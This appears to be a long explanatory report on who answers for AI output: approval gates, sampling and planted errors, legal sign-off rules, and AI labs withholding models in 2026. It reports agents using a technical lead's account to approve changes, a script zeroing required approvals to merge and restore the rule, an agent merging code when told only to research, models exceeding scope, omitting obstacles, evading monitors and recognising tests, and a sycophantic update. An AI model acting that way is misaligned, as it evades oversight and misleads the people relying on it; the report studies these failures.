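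Manji, the technical lead, had personally decided some of these approvals and left others to an agent, without recording which. Nobody can now tell who decided each of the 71 approvals, so they don't prove that 71 human decisions were missing. To prevent this uncertainty, Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting approvals only from accounts that no agent can use. An agent's own note that a person agreed would not be independent evidence.

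A platform can also record a conditional approval as an unconditional one. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. The platform recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. Similarly, if the insurer's specialist writes "fine once we confirm the date" beside an approve button, the reply may go out at once. The gate should therefore treat a conditional approval as a refusal until someone has met the condition.

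### When the approver takes the blame

A signature also identifies someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. Green recounts that the three companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

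*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) calls a person in this position a "liability sink", an idea close to the "moral crumple zone". Contract terms that make the user responsible for checking can have a similar effect. Blaming the approver is unfair, and it can keep a faulty system in use. If the insurer treats each wrong reply as the specialist's mistake, it has little reason to reduce her queue or find an owner for the document.

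Ryan and colleagues recommend setting out everyone's tasks, including those of developers and managers, before an accident. For each approval, the insurer could also record how many drafts the specialist had that day, how long she had this one open, what evidence her screen showed and who set her quota. If she approved 400 drafts in six hours, an investigator could then ask the manager who set that quota to explain it. She could still be at fault if she had six minutes to check a draft and a clear warning about it, but used neither.

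### Owning a batch and checking a sample

The head of benefits could own all the coverage replies that meet a written set of conditions. She would then approve a few rules a month instead of 400 drafts a day, and would have time to understand each decision. Romanchuk and Bondar propose this kind of batch ownership but do not test it.

A person can also approve a batch superficially. At Manji's company, an agent built a redesign as a chain of eight pull requests, and an engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. The agent then merged seven of them down the chain in 58 seconds, before the automatic tests on six of the updated pull requests had started. The engineer later approved the combined change, which covered 1,325 lines in 56 files. The tests then passed, and the change entered the main code. Manji thinks it is reasonable to check only the combined change, but no one can tell from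 the records how closely the engineer examined it. The head of benefits should therefore have to record what she examined before she accepts a batch.

A specialist can check a sample of the drafts. Suppose she fully checks 60 random drafts out of each day's 400 and recognises every fault in them. If 2% of the drafts are faulty, that is eight a day, and the chance that her sample contains none of them is about 27%. If an outdated set of documents raises the share to 10%, that chance falls below 1%, so she would almost certainly find at least one on the first day.

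Rare faults take longer to appear in the sample. At 400 drafts on each of 250 working days, the assistant writes 100,000 a year. If 50 of these rely on the ownerless document and the specialist samples 15% of all drafts, she will see seven or eight of them a year. On average, between five and six customers will receive such a reply before she sees the first one. The insurer therefore still needs the owner check for this kind of fault, and should use the random sample to look for faults that no rule anticipates.

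### Limiting the volume

Romanchuk and Bondar's other way to preserve individual responsibility is to keep the rate at which outputs are generated (G) below the rate at which people can review them (H). Naito expresses the same limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the review time for each and C is the reviewers' total time. If 400 drafts take six minutes each to review and the specialist has six hours, the specialist can review only 60 of them, or 15%.

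Hiring helps for a limited time if the volume keeps growing. If the total review work rises by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

A cap on volume stops that growth. Naito's model is uncalibrated, and it addresses institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how much outsiders send them. The insurer can't stop customers from asking questions either, but it can decide when the assistant drafts an answer for approval. The New York health system generated drafts for every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave its staff more to look through for no benefit.

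The insurer can also shorten L, the time a proper check takes. If the screen opened the policy document at the relevant sentence and showed who last confirmed it, a check might take three minutes instead of six, and one specialist could handle 120 drafts a day. The remaining 280 would still need a batch owner, another specialist or a notice of when the customer can expect an answer. Because a cap makes some customers wait, the insurer should review urgent treatments first.

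Sometimes the assistant may not be worth using. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its work and later correcting it takes people less time than doing the work by hand. Suppose a specialist can write a coverage reply herself in eight minutes. The assistant drafts one in seconds, but checking the draft takes her six minutes, and 2% of approved drafts later need two and a half hours of work on complaints and corrections, which adds an average of three minutes per reply. The assistant then makes the overload worse, because each reply takes nine minutes of people's time instead of eight.

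### Planted errors

Randomly sampling the assistant's drafts provides little evidence of how well the specialist catches faults, because few of the drafts may contain any. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a sample of 100 outputs contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The insurer can get a better estimate by planting drafts with known faults among the real ones, as long as the gate blocks every planted draft from reaching a customer.

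Suppose the specialist catches 18 of 20 planted faults, or 90%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 70% to 97%, so the insurer should collect results over several weeks. The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real faults she misses. If she catches 70% of the planted faults and finds 14 real ones, there were probably about 20 real ones (14 ÷ 0.7), of which she missed about six. This estimate is valid only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. A wrong plan name is easy to spot, so the set should include omitted conditions and lapsed documents.

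Planting may also keep her alert, since Naito notes that reviewers disproportionately miss rare errors. But twenty planted drafts a day, at six minutes each, would take two of her six hours, while five would take half an hour. If the results determine her pay or discipline, she may also learn to recognise the planted drafts instead of checking every draft carefully. The results are more useful for setting her workload. If she catches 90% of faults at 60 drafts a day and 50% at 120, the insurer knows roughly where H lies.

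### The power to refuse

None of these measures helps if the specialist can't say no. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, compares two reviewers with the same formal authority to reject outputs, one who has time and support to disagree and one who has to clear several hundred outputs by the end of the day. The insurer should therefore pay its specialist for careful decisions instead of the number of approvals, and hold any draft she has not reached when her shift ends. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* adds that someone must have the power to suspend the whole system. The specialist would need that power if she kept finding the same fault.

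Her refusal also has to stop the reply from being sent. Jarmak warns that a system can record a rejection and still leave a way for the action to proceed. At Manji's company, agents using the technical lead's account could change the rules they worked under. One script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. On another occasion, an agent that had been told to do research and take no action merged two changes. The insurer can test its gate by having the specialist reject a dummy reply to a test account and checking whether it arrives. The assistant should have no access to her account or the gate's settings.

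Refusals can be wrong too, as Green's evidence on judges shows, so a second specialist should check a sample of the refused drafts. If the first specialist almost never refuses a draft, the planted errors can show whether the drafts are good or she has stopped reading them.

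## Existing rules that tie release to a named person

Publishers, courts and software projects already require someone to answer for certain work before they accept it. Their rules differ in what that person must assert and in what happens if the assertion is missing or false.

| Rule | Who answers | What they assert | If nobody does, or it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on published AI text | A person or company with editorial responsibility | Someone reviewed the substance | The publisher must label the text or risk a fine |
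| Medical journals' authorship rule | Each listed author | They approved the final version and will answer for the work | The journal refuses the listing, or later corrects or retracts the paper |
| Open-source sign-off | The contributor | They have the right to submit the code | The project refuses the code |
| US federal court filings | A lawyer, or a party without one | They made a reasonable inquiry | The court strikes an unsigned paper and may punish a false assertion |
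| Terms of AI coding tools | The customer | Nothing about any particular output | The customer bears the loss |

### AI-written text in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains a rule that resembles a release gate. It applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for non-private purposes. Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, deployers who publish a text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A separate exception covers uses the law authorises for investigating crime.

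The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require that review to be done by someone with relevant knowledge, who must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review, a quick approval or having an editorial policy doesn't count. If one AI system edits another's articles and a person corrects only the grammar, the publisher must label the articles.

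The exception also lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after sign-off. This is similar to the rule that ties an approval to the hash of a text, but looser, because correcting a comma would not void the approval.

Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to find out easily who they are and how to contact them. They can be an individual, an editorial board or a company, so the "named person" may not be a human being. The reviewer can be someone other than the holder of editorial responsibility. For example, a publisher could hire a freelance fact-checker and hold editorial responsibility itself. The same party then has both authority and capacity only if the company counts as one entity. Under the guidelines, employees who follow a company's instructions are not separate deployers. A fine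 would therefore fall on the company, which makes it harder to use the editor who approved the text as a scapegoat.

The rule would not apply to the insurer's reply to its customer, because the guidelines exclude private correspondence. Their example is a news summary that only the person who asked a chatbot for it can see. The rule would probably apply to an AI-written article on the insurer's public website that compares diets for a disease. The insurer would then have to review or label that article, even though a wrong reply about coverage could do its reader more harm.

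Two other parts of the guidance are closer to the insurer's case. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Jones Walker also points out in *Label Me This* (2026) that AI agents must disclose the person on whose behalf they act. The customer would then know that the reply comes from the insurer, but not whether anyone there can vouch for it.

### What applies now

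Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period, which ended on 2 December, was for machine-readable marks on the output of AI systems already on the market. Publishers do not have to label texts they published before 2 August, but the Commission's guidelines require a label on an unreviewed text that a system wrote before that date and a publisher released afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

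A more demanding duty requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it (Farrag and Saber, 2026, *Where Accountability Lives*). This comes close to requiring that the same person have both authority and capacity. The rules for most high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

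A deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the rule. Verdict describes a new complaints tool and a list of more than 180 organisations that have committed to a voluntary code of practice. No fine under Article 50 appears to have been reported by early December, four months after the rule took effect, so it is too early to judge how strictly authorities will apply the rule.

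Checking compliance may be difficult. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains that the code's signatories commit to having a policy for human review before publication and someone with editorial responsibility, but they do not have to document each review. If a publisher claims that an editor fact-checked a particular article, an investigator may find only a general description of how such checks are supposed to work.

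The rule also doesn't block any text, since a publisher that skips the review can still release an article, however inaccurate, by labelling it. Jones Walker objects that readers can't learn from a label whether the text is accurate, who will answer for it or how to respond to an error. The firm also cites research finding that warning labels on some false items can make unlabelled ones seem more credible. Under Article 50, readers would have some reason to trust unlabelled text more, but only if publishers actually carry out the reviews.

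In British press regulation, IPSO's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* explains that the same code applies whatever tools a newspaper uses, and that the publisher is always responsible for what it publishes. The publisher must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. The EU exception contains no duty to correct, although correction is one of the five questions in the test for traceable responsibility.

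### Authors of scientific papers

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the research, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. In 2023, the committee added that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

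An accountable author makes sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work. The author doesn't have to understand every calculation but should know which co-author is responsible for each part. A pilot who relies on a mechanic is in a similar position.

The rule against AI authors does not necessarily keep AI-written text out of a paper. Researchers can use AI to help write a paper if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. A journal can enforce the ban by reading the list of authors, but that doesn't show whether they checked what the model wrote. If they didn't, the journal may have to correct or retract the paper after people have read it.

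### Code from outside contributors

Open-source projects accept code from people the maintainers have never met. Many, including the Linux kernel, require each contributor to add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. By adding it, the contributor certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. They do not promise that the code works or that they understand it.

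AI-written code makes that statement harder to sign. In 2025, QEMU, a project that makes software to imitate computer hardware, began declining such code. Its maintainers reasoned that the copyright status of a model's output was unsettled, so contributors could not credibly certify that they had the right to submit it. The Linux kernel's guidance allows AI assistance but forbids AI agents from adding the sign-off, because only a person can certify the code's origin. AI-written code therefore meets the kernel's rule if the contributor reviews and signs it.

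*Human Responsible* (2026), a template from AI Contribution Policies that any project can adopt, requires more than a statement of origin. By submitting, contributors affirm that they wrote the work themselves, tested it, understand every part, and will answer reviewers in their own words. Maintainers can reject code that a contributor cannot explain line by line. This is close to a test of capacity, and a maintainer can apply it by asking about the code.

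Under the EU's Article 50, a label makes it lawful to publish an unreviewed text, but under the template, disclosing AI use does not make a contribution acceptable, and the project may close it automatically. Because contributors may use any tools in private, those who rely heavily on AI have a reason not to disclose it.

Maintainers can also close a contribution on suspicion, without proof or explanation, and repeated or deliberate violations lead to a ban. This saves volunteers' time, but it will also block some legitimate contributions, and the template includes an apology for this in advance. Losing one good contribution may do a project little harm, but an insurer could not reasonably withhold an answer from a customer on the same basis.

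### Lawyers' signatures

Courts provide by far the most evidence of enforcement. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign each paper filed with a federal court, and people without a lawyer must sign their own. The rule's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the court to strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. Anyone who signs, files or later argues from a paper also certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", it has no improper purpose and its legal arguments have a proper basis.

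Under an older version of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a signature certified that the signer had read the paper. The current wording is less specific and leaves more room to argue about what a reasonable inquiry involves, but judges have not accepted merely asking a chatbot.

The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer who tried something close to that in a New York trademark case. He put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in it did not exist. When asked to explain, he filed a response with another false citation, then a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default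 judgment, so his client lost the case. In October the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The judge held that even if the lawyer's explanation were true, he would have broken Rule 11 by "submitting cases without reading them".

Penalties vary widely. A Louisiana lawyer's clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. In Ontario, a lawyer who used fabricated citations has to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called that the highest such figure from any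 Canadian court or tribunal. Muyskens's *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered a lawyer to pay fees and removed him from the case.

### Whether punishment prevents bad filings

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

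The count has roughly tripled in less than ten months, so the threat of punishment has clearly not stopped the problem. The increase doesn't show that the duty is useless, because more people now use AI to write filings, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. Nobody has counted the filings in which a lawyer found the errors in time, so the database can't show how many faulty filings the duty prevents.

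Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 1,100 US cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026. The analysis found more than $1.15 million in recorded fines and other monetary sanctions, an average of about $1,000 per case. Some courts gave only a warning for errors that led to large fines or suspension in other courts.

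The more basic weakness of the court's gate is that a court normally accepts a signed brief without checking what the signature certifies. It doesn't look up the citations, and the opponent or the judge finds the invented cases later. Part of that search would be easy to automate. Of the 3,609 errors in LawDistrict's analysis, 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, which a program could look for in a legal database before the court accepted the brief. Another 20% were false quotations, which a program could check against the published opinions. But 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and someone would still have to read the cases to find those.

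One US state has amended its rules to make the assertion more exact. Filings must now include a statement verifying that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer who signs that statement cannot easily claim later that someone else was responsible for checking the cases.

### When the signer did not check

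Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers used ChatGPT for part of a brief and did not verify a case it had invented. She knew that other partners would review her work, and they did, but the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The court fined the firm $50,000 and an individual lawyer $10,000.

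The case resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the programmers and commanders. The firm had also weakened its own gate. Its leadership and IT department once had to approve any use of AI in a brief beforehand, but by then the firm required only that the user review the output meticulously. Fining the firm as well as the lawyer was sensible, because the firm decided how its lawyers checked each other's work.

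A signature can also appear without the signer's involvement. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York case in which a lawyer let others use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief with his typed signature still contained a chatbot's remark that it had produced "a revised and more coherent version". The court treated his Rule 11 duties as ones he could not delegate, and imposed a joint financial penalty on him and his client. Agents at Manji's software company similarly approved changes through the technical lead's account, but nobody there had a comparable duty to a court.

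In these cases, punishing the signer is mostly fair. A lawyer has access to legal databases and the training to read a case, and can check in a few minutes whether a citation exists. The argument is weaker for people who represent themselves, who were involved in 60% of the US cases in LawDistrict's analysis. They sign the same certification, but many have neither the training nor a subscription to a good database, so the rule holds them responsible for a check they aren't equipped to do. Clients can also suffer when their lawyer skips a check that only the lawyer could have made, as the defendant in the trademark case did.

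### Terms that make the customer responsible

Software vendors place responsibility on customers by contract. Farrag and Saber compared the product documentation of four AI coding tools with 18 sets of terms and policies from seven companies. For each of nine steps in a software project, from assigning a task to deploying the code, they noted who may act, who must check and what record remains.

They found the sharpest mismatch at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its terms make the customer responsible for evaluating the code it suggests and for all the risks of using it. Yet Cursor offers a feature that evaluates a change and approves it without a person if the estimated risk is below a level the customer has set. The feature has some limits; for example, it won't approve a change if an automatic review that the customer has switched on reports findings that need a person. When it does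 approve a change, the record is an ordinary approval that doesn't show whether a person or the product made the judgement.

Farrag and Saber acknowledge that this is not a legal contradiction. A customer can delegate the evaluation, even to Cursor's own software, and remain responsible for it under the contract. But the contract then establishes only who bears the loss. None of the documents they collected shows that a customer carried out the check the terms require.

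GitHub's terms and product are somewhat more consistent with each other. Its coding agent cannot approve or merge its own changes, so a person must, and the terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate the output. The three main documents for business customers contain no such duty, although other law may impose one. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the reviewer approved the change.

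The study covers only what companies publish, so it doesn't show how customers behave. Its findings about missing rules and records need some caution, because an earlier version made eight claims that a vendor's documentation lacked something, and other readers refuted five of them. The findings about Cursor's terms and approval feature are more secure because they rest on what the documents contain.

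If the insurer bought its assistant on similar terms, it would be responsible for each coverage reply but no better able to check one. The insurer can reasonably take responsibility for whether the policy document is in force, because the vendor cannot know this. But the vendor does know how the search tool chooses between old and new versions of a document, and a fair contract would require it to explain this. Without that explanation, the insurer accepts liability for errors it has no practical way to foresee, and may pass the blame on to its benefits specialist.

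### Making an assertion that someone can check

A claim of care is easier to disprove when it names a specific check. In a New York case reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a lawyer who had signed two briefs with invented cases told the court that she followed "a structured and diligent process", which would have been hard to refute on its own. But she also said that she manually compared case names and citations with legal databases. The judge called this obviously false, since any such check would have exposed the invented cases at once, and fined her $2,500.

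Under the same principle, the insurer's specialist could approve a reply by confirming three statements instead of pressing a button marked "approved". She would confirm that the customer belongs to this plan, that she has read the relevant passage of the policy document, and that the document's manager confirmed on a stated date that it is in force. The gate can check the membership and the date against the insurer's records before it sends the reply, but it can't establish whether she read the passage carefully. If the reply turns out to be wrong, though, the insurer can find out whether she misread the document or the manager confirmed one that had lapsed.

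## Holding back or limiting a whole model

An insurer that licenses a language model can check each reply, but the laboratory that trained the model has already decided whether the public may use it at all. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back or restricted a finished model. In their accounts, both companies say much more about their reasons than about who made the decision.

### How a laboratory decides

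A laboratory tests a sample of the model's behaviour and compares the results with a standard, and someone then decides what to do. Part of the comparison can be statistical, as in AGO's test of a new version against the old one, but much of it is judgement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's flagship models, lists many such tests. Some test whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, and others test whether it misleads users, for example about a broken search tool. OpenAI also simulated its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, to forecast how the model might misbehave after release. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research also ran tests.

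A sample can miss a rare fault. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If users give the model a million tasks a day, it will go wrong about 100 times a day. The laboratory would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The bar for holding back or limiting a model is often a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds. A company may still release a model that reaches one. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity,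 and released it in November 2026 with stronger safeguards.

There are several options between full release and none, and most of them narrow who may use the model or for what.

| Decision | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selected partners only, for one purpose | Claude Mythos Preview, April |
| A small preview before general release | GPT-5.6, June |
| Public release with some requests blocked | Claude Fable 5, June |
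| Public release, with riskier settings for approved users only | GPT-6.2 Astra, November |
| No release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September |

A laboratory doesn't always decide alone whether to hold back or limit a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began the release with a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to.

### Mythos Preview: limited for what it could do

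The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, was Anthropic's first for a model it did not make generally available. Early signs in training suggested that the model was unusually capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

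Further tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill is useful for both repairing software and attacking it. Anthropic decided to offer the model only to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, so that defenders could use it first.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to limit access to Mythos Preview. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as those from biological weapons or from models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic concluded that these risks remained low, and said in a footnote to the card that the limit did not stem from the policy. The limit wasn't a response to generally bad behaviour either. Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned by essentially every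 measure, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

The card acknowledges that some of the evidence was weak. The model scored so highly on many of the most objective tests that they could no longer show the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and on reports from its staff, which it considers less reliable. Late in the evaluation, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

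Experts tested the model's usefulness for biological weapons on an earlier snapshot without safeguards, because those trials took longer to run. Automatic tests suggested that the snapshot's relevant abilities were comparable to the final model's. The insurer would require a closer match between an approved reply and the one it sends, but repeating slow expert trials for every snapshot would be impractical.

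At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model changes the company's published assessment of risk. Limiting access to the model was a separate decision. Anthropic gives its reasons for the limit but says only that "we decided", without identifying who had the authority to set or lift it.

Anthropic widened access on 9 June, according to The Next Web, by releasing Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It kept Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, from the public. The company had moved from limiting who could use the model to limiting what most people could use it for, so safety now depended much more on its classifiers. Users also needed to know when those limits applied. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course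 within days, after critics objected that it was quietly downgrading some requests.

The US government then restricted Fable 5, and the model went offline on 12 June. The concern, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, was that if people could easily bypass the safeguards, the public would have much the same dangerous abilities that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass before restoring access. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that this was impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code can also find the flaws in insecure code. Anthropic eventually restored Fable 5 with a stricter classifier, so it could evidently strengthen the safeguard, but the new classifier also wrongly blocked more requests.

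### The sycophantic update of 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had good test results, but it made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

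The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about a day, and later described the launch as the wrong call.

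The gate did not test for sycophancy, so the update could not fail on it. The user trial was also a poor substitute for such a test. If people tend to prefer answers that flatter them, a trial that measures their preferences will favor flattery, just as training on their ratings does. Adding more users to the trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add tests for sycophancy.

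### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld for how it behaved

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave these reasons in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes the faults in more detail. The model could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable when explaining what it had done, but it was less likely to give up on a difficult task. Jain described a trade-off between these qualities, which is plausible because a model that learns to get past obstacles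 may also get past deliberate restrictions.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from another that OpenAI made that month. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this agent ran on a different model. Press accounts disagree on whether OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or cancelled it. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* calls it a delay, while Digital Trends reports that OpenAI scrapped the release but would keep refining the underlying model.

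The next Astra model released publicly appears to have been GPT-6.2, which OpenAI described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* of 17 November 2026. Results on the two earlier problems were mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests progress on staying within scope. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

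OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, and seven weeks later released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra on one aspect of that reporting. This may still have been reasonable. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have misled users in more serious ways. However, the comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain's statement also gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell how many omissions would have been too many. Developers who build their own agents on GPT-6.2 may need to write similar instructions.

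The tests may also have become less informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it will behave in use. thezvi therefore reads the similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone can't establish this, but they are weaker evidence of safety than the same scores from a model that didn't recognise the tests.

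### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays. Press accounts often report only one or combine two. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports a six-week delay to the public release of the latest model. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) correctly reports that the six weeks apply to training but omits the hold on releases.

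The original essay, by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents them as separate steps among the company's voluntary actions.

| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| General release of some new frontier models | Classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough | When the classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Further testing and stronger monitoring | No date given |
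| Pretraining, the first main stage of training, of the next model | Better security and alignment | January instead of November, or later |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | To limit how far AI can build its own successors | 14 days after training |

The hold on general release is the most similar of these to the release gates discussed so far, because the models existed and Anthropic judged that their safeguards fell below its standard. The limit on internal use is also a gate, but the users are the company's own staff. The pretraining delay, by contrast, applies to a model that hasn't been trained yet. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to make its model weights harder to steal.

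Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its training delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also kept releasing products, including new Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The article concedes that Anthropic probably delayed something, because its October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

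The objection applies most strongly to the condition for ending the delay. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but it is hard for anyone else to check whether Anthropic is satisfied. Anthropic had used a firmer rule earlier in the year, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. An evaluator could check such criteria one by one.

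### Where these decisions meet responsibility

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. The November delays concerned safeguards, security and the pace of development. None of these decisions depended on whether someone could answer for an output. A model could pass all of these tests and still tell the insurer's customer that her plan covers the treatment, based on a document that nobody maintains.

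But OpenAI's two complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra correspond closely to authority and capacity. An agent that goes beyond its authorised scope acts without approval from anyone entitled to give it. The person in charge loses the capacity to judge an agent's work properly when the agent gives a misleading account of it.

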